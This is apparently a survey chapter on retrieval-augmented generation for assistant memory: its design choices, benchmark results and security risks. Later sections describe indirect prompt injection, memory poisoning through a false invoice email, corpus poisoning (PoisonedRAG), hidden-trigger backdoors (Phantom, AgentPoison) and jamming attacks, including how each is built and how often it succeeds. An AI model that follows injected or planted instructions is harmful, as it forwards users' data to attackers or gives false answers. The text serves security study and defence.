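# Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Conversational Memory and Its Security Risks

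## Retrieval, conversational memory and the security properties at stake

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a program searches a store of text for passages relevant to a query and gives them to a language model together with the query. A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and changing them takes more training. RAG keeps some of the knowledge outside the model, in text that people can read and edit without retraining. Developers of AI assistants now also use RAG on the assistant's own past conversations, which the system stores and searches in later sessions. Some of the safeguards around a collection of documents are lost when RAG is used this way.

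### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name and the basic pipeline. Their store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and most later systems follow the same steps in outline:

1. Split the texts. The researchers cut every article into separate chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all.
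2. Embed each chunk. An encoder (itself a neural network) turns the chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together.
3. Index the embeddings, in a data structure that finds near neighbours without comparing the query against all 21 million.
4. Retrieve. An encoder embeds the query too, and the search returns the k chunks that score highest against it. This is top-k retrieval; Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10.
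5. Generate. The model receives the query joined to what the search returned, and writes an answer.

The score in step 4 is commonly cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers in $a$ and $b$) and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The value is 1 when $a$ and $b$ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The following example uses invented embeddings of three numbers each, though real ones have hundreds or more. The query "How long do customers have to pay?" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

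| Stored passage | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers must pay invoices within 30 days. | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| The accounts office closes at noon on Fridays. | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 12/25 = 0.48 |
| The canteen serves soup on Tuesdays. | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

With k = 2, the search returns the payment rule and the office hours. If somebody adds the sentence "Customers must pay invoices within 90 days," its embedding and score will be nearly the same as the true rule's, because the two sentences cover the same subject in nearly the same words. The new sentence pushes the office hours out of the top two, and the model receives both the 30-day and the 90-day rule. The similarity formula doesn't account for who wrote a passage, when it was written, or whether it is true, so the system has to handle these outside the similarity score.

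(Lewis and colleagues actually ranked by the plain dot product, which gives the same order as the cosine when all the embeddings have the same length. In one of their two variants the model also scored an answer $y$ to the query $x$ separately for each retrieved chunk $z$, and the system then added up the results, weighted by how well each chunk had matched: $p(y|x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z)$. Systems today mostly skip this and paste all k passages into a single prompt.)

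An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how strongly the system's answers depend on its index. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same trained system who held each one, once with an index built from 2016 Wikipedia and once with one built from 2018 Wikipedia. With the matching index, it answered about 70% correctly for either year. With the wrong index, it correctly named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Lewis and colleagues rightly presented this as an advantage, because an editor can correct the system by correcting a text, without retraining it. But anyone who can change the index can also change the answers, and the researchers conceded that no external source is likely ever to be entirely factual.

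### What conversational memory is

Researchers use "memory" to mean several things. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts them into the model's weights, its context window, and external stores that a program writes to and searches. The context window is the text the model can process at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any passages a search has returned. Lewis and colleagues also called their Wikipedia index a memory, although it contained no conversations.

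Conversational memory here means an external store that keeps past conversations, or facts derived from them, between sessions. Each retrievable item in the store is a memory record, which can be a turn of dialogue, a summary, an extracted fact such as "the user is vegetarian", or a note linked to other notes. The memory writer is the model or program that decides what to store and how to word it.

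A larger context window does not replace conversational memory. It improves recall within a session, but nothing carries over to the next session unless another component saves it (Lin, Hao and colleagues, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026). A long window also lacks deletion, access control and selective search through months of history (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026).

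A model's weights last, but they are a poor place to store facts about one user. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores strongest among the options on provenance (a trustworthy account of where a record came from and who caused it to be stored), permissions and deletion logs. They rate memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion, because a fact spread over many weights is hard to find and remove. The ratings for external stores describe what such stores make possible, and a given assistant may not record provenance at all.

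Conversational memory shares its machinery with RAG and differs most in how records are written. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes ordinary RAG as drawing on a database that somebody has already filled, whereas an assistant with memory saves its own interactions as it goes. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) says that RAG brings in evidence from outside documents, while memory supplies user-specific information that changes from one interaction to the next. Han and colleagues distinguish memory by its life cycle, since somebody or something must decide what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. That cycle includes consolidation, in which records are summarised, merged, updated or linked after they are first stored. Unlike a document system, where people do the writing, conversational memory has software write records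 as well as read them, often in its own words and often with no person watching.

### Instructions hidden in data

The best-known weakness of systems that feed outside text to a model is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. An attacker can plant the instructions without access to the victim's assistant, by putting them on a public page that a search is likely to return or in an email that the assistant will process.

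*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. In SQL injection, which looks similar, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the user's text as a command. Language models have no such mechanism. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the candidate's CV all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C therefore thinks programmers may never be able to fix prompt injection fully, as they can SQL injection.

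Developers mark the parts of the sequence with delimiters, warnings and labels for roles such as "user" or "tool output". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful practice but no hard security boundary, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide some direct evidence on why in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The training texts were identical except for the role label around them, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they tested text whose style and label disagreed, the models mostly assigned the role that matched the style, so writing that sounded like a user registered as the user's even under a tool-output label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the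 success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

That range shows that an injection can be present and still fail, a distinction that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) emphasizes. Attackers are nevertheless trying injections in practice. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

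An injection read from a web page normally stops affecting the assistant when the session ends. Greshake and colleagues recognized in 2023 that an attacker could make it last longer by getting it copied into the assistant's memory. Memory poisoning is the general term for getting a false or malicious record stored in memory so that it affects later sessions.

### Four security terms, and what a curated collection provides

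In computer security, a principal is a person or system whose identity determines what it may read or write.

- Integrity means that the store's contents, after every write and rewrite, still carry the information and the authority that a later decision will rely on.
- Confidentiality means that principals can neither read nor infer content that they have no right to know.
- Authorisation means checking, before a read or a write goes ahead, that the principal behind it has permission.
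- Deletion means that once somebody removes an item, nobody can get its content back through the system, whether from the item itself or from copies, summaries and indexes made from it.

Integrity can fail without an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe a summariser, authorised to write, that makes a user's tentative remark look like an established fact.

Now take a company that puts its policy handbook and contract templates behind a RAG assistant. A curated collection like this one usually has several protections, most of which have little to do with the retrieval software:

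- Few people can write to it. An outsider who wants a false passage in the index must break into an editor's account or talk an editor into adding it.
- Somebody reviews a text before publication and can refuse it.
- Sources are known. A document has an author, a date and often a version history, so staff can trace a wrong answer back to a passage and a person.
- Several documents state the same fact. If the 30-day payment rule is in the handbook, the contract template and a letter to suppliers, a false passage has to compete with three honest ones, both for the k places and for influence on the answer.
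- Permissions come from the files. If only the personnel office may open the salary folder, the search can apply the same rule to every chunk cut from it (provided that whoever built the index kept track of which chunk came from where).
- Re-indexing follows a correction. An editor fixes the document, the system rebuilds its entries in the index, and the old wording stops turning up.

These practices are an organisation's habits, and the pipeline runs without them. An assistant that searches the open web has millions of possible writers and hardly any review, and Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could even use search-engine optimisation to push a planted page up the results. The web does still offer many pages per fact, and each page has an address. Wikipedia lets almost anybody edit, though Lewis and colleagues indexed a frozen copy. A company wiki lies in between. A memory store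 that accepts only what its user explicitly dictates would have fewer writers than the handbook, so memory is not always the looser arrangement. Documents and conversations therefore differ in degree, and document collections have an attack of their own, corpus poisoning, in which an attacker places texts in the collection so that a RAG system gives the answers the attacker wants.

### An invoice assistant and a false email

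We use one example throughout. An assistant with conversational memory handles a user's invoices, and it can read the user's mailbox and send mail. A stranger sends an email falsely claiming that the user wants invoices forwarded to an outside address.

The assistant reads the email, and the memory writer stores a record: "The user wants invoices forwarded to this address." Weeks later, in a new session, the user asks the assistant to deal with the month's invoices. Because the record is about invoices, it ranks among the top k results for the request. The model reads it alongside the request and forwards the invoices. For the attack to work, the system must store the record, retrieve it and then act on it, and each step can fail separately. The write rate, retrieval rate and use rate measure how often each step happens.

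Torres and colleagues describe a closely related attack in which an email falsely claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. They tested attacks of this kind on five existing agent designs.

The stranger's email can state something false about what the user wants without containing a command, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may miss it. The stored record is also more persuasive than the email. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, score the trustworthiness of sources from 0 for unverified outside senders to 1 for authenticated employees. The email rates 0 on that scale, but the stored sentence omits the sender's name and reads like something the user once said. Roy and Basu stress that a single successful write can go on influencing later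 sessions, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

All four security terms apply to this case. Integrity fails because the record is false, and authorisation fails because an outsider caused a write without having the right to do so. Confidentiality fails once the invoices are sent out. The user may eventually notice the odd email and delete it from the mailbox, but the record persists because memory holds a separate copy.

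## How conversations are stored and retrieved as memory

How much of the false invoice email's wording stays in memory depends on the system's design. One system stores the whole message, while another stores only a single sentence that a model wrote about it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) runs five quite different memory systems through the same cycle. The system retrieves records before a session, the assistant does its task, and the system writes to memory once the session ends. (The study was designed to test memory poisoning, and it found all five systems susceptible, though to very different degrees.) The memory writer receives the user's request, the assistant's messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned, so the text of an email that the assistant opened arrives together with the user's own words.

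### Writing a record

The designer first chooses a unit of storage, such as a single turn, a round (one user message and the reply to it) or a whole session. A turn such as "yes, the second one" is unclear without the turns around it, while a session that covers six topics may not match a query about any one of them well. *Memora* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model split the conversation wherever the topic shifts, typically every two to eight messages. Other systems have a model extract facts from the conversation and store those for retrieval instead.

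Something must also trigger each write to memory. In *MemGPT*, by Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), the assistant's own model calls functions that save or edit text. When the conversation fills, say, 70% of the context window, the program inserts a warning so that the model can save what matters. When the window is full, the program replaces a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, with a summary. *Mem0*, by Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), instead uses a separate process. After each exchange, a model receives the two new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation, and returns a list of facts worth keeping. This process can save facts without a decision by the assistant or a request from the user.

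The next step is consolidation. For each new fact, Mem0 fetches the ten most similar stored records, and a model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing record with it, delete a record that it contradicts, or do nothing. No separate check follows, so a single decision by the model can erase a record. MemGPT consolidates by summarising. Each new summary combines the previous one with the messages that have just left the window, so a model repeatedly re-summarises the oldest material.

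Consolidation can also produce records of things nobody stated. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each with its own memory. Whenever the total importance of a character's recent events exceeds a threshold, a model writes "reflections" and stores them beside the observations. For instance, it might infer that a character is passionate about research from memories of him spending hours on a research project. Later searches can return these inferences in the same way as observations.

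### Reading records back

Most systems begin with the similarity search that document RAG uses. Many add a keyword search, commonly with BM25, a formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

*Generative Agents* also scores each record by how recently the system retrieved it and how important it is:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency}+\alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance}+\alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

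Relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the record. Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the system last retrieved the record, so it halves about every six simulated days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a model gives when the record enters the store. The model gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and asking somebody out on a date an 8. The program rescales each component so that its lowest value among the records is 0 and its highest is 1, then adds the three with every weight $\alpha$ set to 1.

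Graph search uses a structure in which people, places and things are nodes and each fact is an edge joining two of them. It finds nodes or facts that resemble the query, then follows the edges outward for a few steps. This can find a record that shares no words with the query, such as the employer of a friend the user just mentioned. However, the quality of the graph depends on the model that built it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), which reviews one family of graph memories, attributes many of the remaining errors to entity extraction and fewer to the search itself.

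The last option is to skip the search and keep the memory in the context window all the time, which works for small stores. *Mem-α* (2025) keeps a summary of at most 512 tokens in context, and MemGPT keeps key facts about the user in a fixed-size block. Because this memory is always present, a planted record in it would have a retrieval rate of 100%.

### A worked example: the user moves to a new city

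Suppose a user tells the assistant in January that they live in Leeds, and mentions in June that they have moved to Bristol. The next day they ask, "Where do I live?" The embeddings below are invented, and the query's embedding is (3, 4, 0).

| Record | Embedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Leeds. | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| The user has moved to Bristol. | (2, 2, 1) | 14/15 = 0.93 |
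| The user wants to join a gym. | (0, 3, 4) | 12/25 = 0.48 |

With k = 2, the search returns both cities. The old one comes first because the question's wording is closer to "lives in" than to "has moved to".

Now apply the *Generative Agents* score. Say the system wrote the Bristol record 24 hours ago, last retrieved the Leeds record 240 hours ago and last retrieved the gym record 480 hours ago. The recency values are 0.887, 0.300 and 0.090. Say also that the model rated the move 8 for importance, the Leeds record 5 and the gym 2. After rescaling:

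| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Bristol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2.94 |
| Gym | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bristol now comes first, but Leeds is still in the top two. The improvement is also fragile, because recency is measured from the last retrieval and this search retrieved both records. If the user asks again an hour later, the two records will tie on recency, and only the importance rating will keep Bristol ahead (2.94 against 2.50). Had the model rated both records 8, Leeds would rank first again, by 3.00 to 2.94.

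Reweighting the search can therefore reorder the two facts, but it doesn't record that one has replaced the other. The memory system has to record the replacement when it writes to memory, or give the model enough information to work it out.

### Five designs, and what each keeps of the original words

**Mem0** stores short facts in the model's wording, and its search returns only those facts. When the Bristol fact arrives, the search for similar records should find the Leeds record, and the model should delete it. Similarity search then returns only Bristol, but the assistant can no longer answer "Where did I live in February?" If the model deletes a record by mistake, nothing in the fact store shows what it contained. Chhikara and colleagues also built a graph version, which marks an outdated relationship as invalid but keeps it so that the system can still reason about the past.

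**A-MEM** (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores each message in a note with its original text, its time, links to related notes, and keywords, tags and a description written by a model. The embedding covers both the message and the model's additions, so those additions affect which searches find the note. When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar existing notes, and a model decides which of them to link to it and may rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code uses one model call to build the note and a second for both the linking and the rewriting. If a user moves away from Leeds, the old note and the new one both stay in the store. The model may add to the old note's description that the user has since left, but no step in the design takes the old note out of use.

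**Zep**, a commercial memory service that runs on an open-source graph engine called Graphiti, keeps the raw messages as "episodes" and extracts dated facts from them. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four timestamps for each fact, which record when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system retired it. A model compares each new fact with related old ones. If it finds a contradiction, the system sets the end date of the old fact to the start date of the new one. If a user moves from Leeds to Bristol in June, for example, the assistant can still answer where they lived in February. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* uses a similar example for this design. Because newer information always takes precedence, a recent false email would also override a correct older fact. Indexes link facts and episodes in both directions, so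 a developer can trace a fact to the message behind it. Zep's product documentation, *Context Graph overview*, also lists source episodes among the things the graph represents.

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time when it retrieves, which is a fair criticism of the search itself. Zep's basic searches use similarity, keywords and graph distance, and one of its optional reordering steps favours facts that come up often in the conversation, which could well favour the old city. However, Zep includes each fact's date range in the text it gives the model. The fact about Leeds may still take up a place in the results, but its dates show that it is no longer current.

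**MemGPT**, now the open-source project Letta, splits memory between the context window and external storage. The context window holds fixed instructions, the small block of key facts (the working context) and a queue of recent messages that begins with the running summary. External storage consists of a database of every message and an archive for longer texts, and the model searches both with function calls. When the user moves, the model can replace "Leeds" with "Bristol" in the working context. Both original messages stay in the database indefinitely, but the model sees them only if it searches for them.

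**Memora** files each fact under a heading that says what the fact is about, such as the timeline of a particular project. For a new fact, the system finds existing headings above a similarity threshold, and a model judges whether one of them covers the same thing. The system then merges the fact into the matching entry, or creates a new entry if there is no match. Short labels called cue anchors connect entries that share a person or an aspect, so the search can also find entries through these labels. The Leeds and Bristol facts would probably end up in a single entry about the user's home, which may or may not still mention Leeds after the merge. Each entry also links to the episode it came from, which the designer can store as raw text or as a summary of one to three sentences.

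| Design | What the system searches | Original words | The Leeds record after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | Not in the fact store | Deleted (marked invalid in the graph version) |
| A-MEM | Messages with model-written commentary | Kept inside each note | Kept, perhaps with a new description |
| Zep | Dated facts, entities and group summaries | Kept as episodes, with links from the facts | Kept, with an end date |
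| MemGPT | Message database and archive | Kept in the message database | Overwritten in the working context, kept in the database |
| Memora | Headings and cue anchors | Kept if episodes are raw text | Merged with the new fact |

Xia and colleagues tested how much keeping the original text of conversations improves a model's answers. They used the LoCoMo benchmark, a standard set of test questions about long conversations between two people, and had another model judge the answers. Facts together with raw episodes scored 0.863, facts with summarised episodes 0.838, and facts alone 0.833. Raw episodes without any facts scored 0.851, so most of the value was in the text itself. Including the raw text takes about 8,500 tokens per question, compared with 1,850 for facts alone. A developer paying for tokens could reasonably give up three points of accuracy to use less than a quarter as many.

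For somebody investigating the invoice fraud, the difference matters more than a three-point gap. With Zep, they could trace the fact back to the text that produced it, whereas Mem0's store would contain only the sentence about the user's wishes. The assistant gains less, because the model may not read the original before acting, even if it is kept.

### What LongMemEval found about storage, search keys and time

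*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most later work on assistant memory uses. It has 500 questions testing five abilities: recalling a detail, combining several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the user never supplied the information. For each question, human experts wrote the evidence, and models then acted out conversations in which the user reveals it indirectly. For example, a user who has bought a car asks about car insurance. Experts edited these sessions, and the researchers scattered them among unrelated ones. The shorter version, LongMemEval-S, has roughly 50 sessions per question, or about 115,000 tokens. The longer version has 500 sessions per question, or about 1.5 million tokens.

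Their experiments on the longer version separate the text that the system returns from the key, the text that it matches against the query.

- **Unit.** With GPT-4o answering, returning single rounds worked better than returning whole sessions. Replacing either with summaries or extracted facts lowered accuracy, because details disappeared. Questions that combine several sessions were the exception, and there the uniform, simplified facts helped.
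- **Keys.** Facts did more good in the key than as a replacement for the text. When the key was the round itself, the top ten results contained 69% of the evidence. With extracted facts as the only key, this fell to 65%. With the round and its facts together it rose to 78%, and GPT-4o's accuracy went from 67% to 72%.
- **Time.** The researchers also indexed records by the dates of the events in them, and had a model turn phrases like "last weekend" into a date range that filtered the search. On questions about time, this improved retrieval by 11.3% on average for rounds and 6.8% for sessions, provided a strong model worked out the range. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, often invented ranges or missed them, and most of the gain disappeared.

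Even with perfect retrieval, when GPT-4o received only the sessions containing the evidence, presenting them poorly lowered its score by up to ten points.

Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants by hand, ChatGPT and Coze, both of which kept a list of facts about the user. Annotators typed in short histories of three to six sessions and then asked 97 of the questions. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT, running on the same model but relying on its memory, answered 58% correctly, and Coze 33%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat continued, and Coze often failed to record what users had said indirectly. The test took place in August 2024, so the scores describe products more than two years old, but any system that extracts facts and then consolidates them can fail in both ways.

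### Retrieval against reading the whole history

If a model can read 115,000 tokens at once, a developer might skip retrieval and put the whole conversation history in the prompt. Three groups have compared the two approaches on LongMemEval-S.

| Test | Answering model | Whole history | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.2% | 71.2% (Zep) |
| Xia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6% | 87.4% (Memora) |
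| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 78.0% (plain RAG), 64.0% (best memory system) |

The 22.2% in the last row, from *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), probably makes long context look weaker than it is. The researchers dropped the oldest messages to keep the history within 100,000 tokens, which may have removed some of the evidence. All three answering models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably miss less in a long history. The savings in tokens and time are harder to dispute. With Zep, GPT-4o received about 1,600 tokens per question instead of the full history of 115,000, and answered in under three seconds instead of 29.

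Retrieval is less accurate than using the full history for one kind of question, those about what the assistant said earlier. GPT-4o answered 94.6% of these correctly with the full history and 80.4% with Zep, and Memora shows the same pattern (98.2% against 78.6%). A likely reason is that the extraction step focuses on facts about the user.

On short histories, giving the model the full conversation works very well. Packer and colleagues reported 93.4% for MemGPT on a test with five earlier sessions, against 35.3% for a model that saw only a summary. Rasmussen and colleagues then gave the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, the full conversation of about 60 messages, and it scored 94.4%. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), with more than 75,000 questions, found that long context could more than double the accuracy of elaborate memory systems when the history was under 150 conversations. It recommends long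 context for roughly the first 30 to 150 conversations, a hybrid up to about 300, and retrieval after that. This seems to conflict with the table, where retrieval wins on LongMemEval-S even though it has only about 50 sessions. The two benchmarks use different questions and memory systems, and the number of conversations is a poor measure of their length, so the thresholds are best treated as rough.

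### Whether similarity search suits dialogue

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, argue that top-k similarity search suits large, varied document collections but works poorly on one person's conversations. The same people, plans and phrases recur, so many records are near-duplicates. A search for the ten most similar records may return ten versions of the same thing and miss the one in which a date changed. Summaries don't solve this, because they keep the shared background and obscure the small differences needed to answer a question.

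xMemory breaks the history into small facts and updates, groups them, and selects records that add information to those it has already chosen. It adds original messages only when they make the answering model less uncertain. On LoCoMo, with GPT-5 nano answering, it scored 50.0 on F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer), compared with 38.9 for plain RAG. The gap was widest on questions about time, where xMemory scored 57.6 and plain RAG scored 29.1. But every other memory system in that comparison also scored above 54 on those questions, including ones that do nothing special about duplicates. Plain RAG may have lacked usable dates, which would be easier to fix than duplicates.

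Zhou and colleagues think that comparisons of this sort often use weak baselines. They tested six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, against plain retrieval from the raw history. On LongMemEval-S, replacing the embedding model raised plain retrieval from 63.2% to 78.0%, above the best memory system's 64.0%. That system was still using the weaker embedding model, so they then tested every method with the same eight retrievers and eight limits on the amount of retrieved text. Raw history still scored higher overall, but by a smaller margin. With one good retriever and 1,000 tokens of context, the best raw-history method scored 73.2% and the best memory system 69.0%. When they bypassed the search and supplied the right records directly, they found that some systems had lost the information when writing it to memory, while others had stored it but failed to retrieve it.

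Their results include questions about facts that change, like the move to Bristol. Plain retrieval got 88.9% of these questions right and the best memory system 79.2%, even though plain retrieval has no way to retire an old fact. Returning both versions of a fact seems to do limited harm when the model can tell which came later. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) also defends plain RAG, and when it uses a model to write summaries, it instructs the model not to replace the raw text.

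This doesn't fully answer Hu and colleagues. In LongMemEval, the evidence is placed among unrelated sessions that Wu and colleagues chose so that they would rarely conflict with it. Such a history contains few near-duplicates, which makes similarity search easier than in one person's real records. An assistant that forwards invoices every month would accumulate dozens of almost identical exchanges, and a change in the payment address might appear in only one of them. On BEAM-100K, the other benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, plain retrieval had a much smaller lead, 56.2% to 53.9%.

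## Poisoning a fixed document collection

When a search returns both "The user lives in Leeds" and "The user has moved to Bristol", both records were made in good faith, and a model can usually work out which one is current. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a false text to the material being searched and words it so that the model will use it instead of the true ones. Researchers developed the attack against document collections, mostly in 2023 and 2024 and on models that are now old. Some of them soon tried it on agents' memories too.

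### Two conditions for a planted text

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, gave the problem its usual form. The attacker picks a question $Q$ and a wrong answer $R$, and adds a small set of texts $\Gamma$ to the collection $D$, without being able to read the collection or query the model that answers. Write $\mathcal{E}_k(Q;D\cup\Gamma)$ for the k texts that the search returns from the poisoned collection. Each planted text $P$ should then meet two conditions:

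$$P\in\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\,D\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{(retrieval condition)}$$

$$\mathrm{LLM}(Q;\,\{P\})=R\qquad\text{(generation condition)}$$

The search must return the planted text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer, $R$, when given only that text. This generation condition is a proxy for the attacker's actual goal, which is for the model to answer $R$ when given all k texts, including any legitimate ones. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that leads the model to answer $R$ by itself is also more likely to do so alongside other texts.

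The two conditions can conflict. A planted copy of the question would nearly always be among the search results because it matches the question exactly, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore combine two pieces of text, $P=S\oplus I$, where $S$ gets the passage retrieved and $I$ states the falsehood. If the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the system uses, $S$ is simply the question. For the payment rule in the company handbook, the planted passage would be the question about how long customers have to pay, followed by a sentence or two giving 90 days. A language model can write $I$, usually within three attempts. An attacker who knows the embedding model can tune $S$ further, but on the Natural Questions benchmark the success rate was 97% either way.

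Removing either piece shows what each one does. On Natural Questions, the question alone reached the results every time and produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. The false statement alone reached them about half the time and succeeded for 69% of questions. (On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time, presumably because its wording was already close enough to the question.)

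For the main experiment, the researchers planted five texts per question, set k to 5 and tested 100 questions on each collection. Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers.

| Collection | Honest texts | Attack success | Success when one of the five retrieved texts is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 48% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 54% |
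| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 44% |

The headline setting favors the attacker because, with five planted texts and five retrieval slots, the model often received only the attacker's texts. The last column shows how much that helped the attack. Retrieving more texts dilutes the planted ones, but with k at 50, when about a tenth of the texts the model received came from the attacker, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. An operator would have trouble noticing the attack from ordinary use, because the planted texts were retrieved for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers.

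### Hidden triggers

An attacker using PoisonedRAG has to guess the question. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) instead ties a single planted document to a word that would occur naturally in many people's questions, such as a brand or a celebrity's name. The attacker tunes the opening of the document so that its embedding is close to queries containing the word and far from the same queries without it. Documents that merely repeated the word never reached the top k. The rest of the document contains an instruction to the model and, for models that resist, a tuned string of tokens to overcome their safety training.

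The search missed the poisoned document for at most 10.7% of queries containing the trigger. Once they had read it, four small open models wrote the hostile opinion the attacker wanted for 80% to 96% of queries, compared with none before the attack. Refusal rates under attack overstate its effect. Gemma-7B refused 67% of questions about Spotify under attack, but it refused 57% without it. The attack also worked on ChatRTX, an Nvidia product that runs RAG over a user's own files.

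Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, used a hidden trigger to attack the memories of agents, which retrieve past tasks and their solutions as examples to imitate. For the trigger, they searched for a short phrase that would move any request containing it into a region of the embedding space that held only the records they had planted. They planted 20 records among 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, four among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and two among about 700 in the memory of an agent that handles health records.

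On average, planted records filled all the retrieved places in 81.2% of tests. When they did, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 59.4% of the time. The end-to-end rate, which counts the final harm (a collision, for example), was 62.6%. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, not the end-to-end rate. The end-to-end rate is hard to interpret because it may include failures that arose in other ways. In one test of the health-records agent running on Llama 3, the agent took the chosen action in only 7.7% of cases after retrieval, yet the attack counted as a success in 68.9%. The main results give no comparable rate for agents that were not attacked.

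Researchers had already attacked agent memory in 2024, but under assumptions that don't fit the invoice assistant. Chen and colleagues let the attacker insert records directly, for instance because a third party hosts the memory, and their attack requires the user's request to contain the attacker's phrase. The stranger in the invoice example can only send an email, and the user writes the later request. The attack by Yang and colleagues is closer to this case because the attacker changes only something the agent reads, and the memory system writes the records.

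The health-records agent originally had four records, and almost every attack the researchers tried worked against such a small store. They added the 700 records to make the test harder. The original result matters for any new assistant, since it will also start with few records.

### Making the system refuse

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) stopped a system from answering a particular question by planting a single "blocker" document, an attack they call jamming. A business could use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Unlike a wrong answer, a refusal gives users nothing to check against other sources, and models refuse often enough that one more looks normal.

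The blocker opens with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. The researchers then changed the rest word by word, keeping the changes that moved the system's reply closer to a refusal. The method requires no knowledge of the models, but at their settings it takes several thousand queries to the victim's system for each blocker.

The search returned the blocker for over 97% of target questions and never for other questions, but the blocker jammed only 28% to 73% of the questions the system had answered before, depending on the model and the collection. Blockers made for one model jammed another at most 19% of the time. A plain, untuned instruction to ignore the other texts jammed up to 90% of questions, but only on models that follow such instructions. Models with higher safety scores were easier to jam, probably because the attack exploits their tendency to refuse.

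### Graph-based retrieval

Microsoft's GraphRAG uses a model to turn a document collection into a graph of entities and relations, much as Zep and the graph version of Mem0 do with conversations. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary poisoning is less effective against GraphRAG than against plain retrieval. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97.4% with plain retrieval to 68.4% with GraphRAG on cybersecurity questions, and from 69.5% to 58.9% on medical ones.

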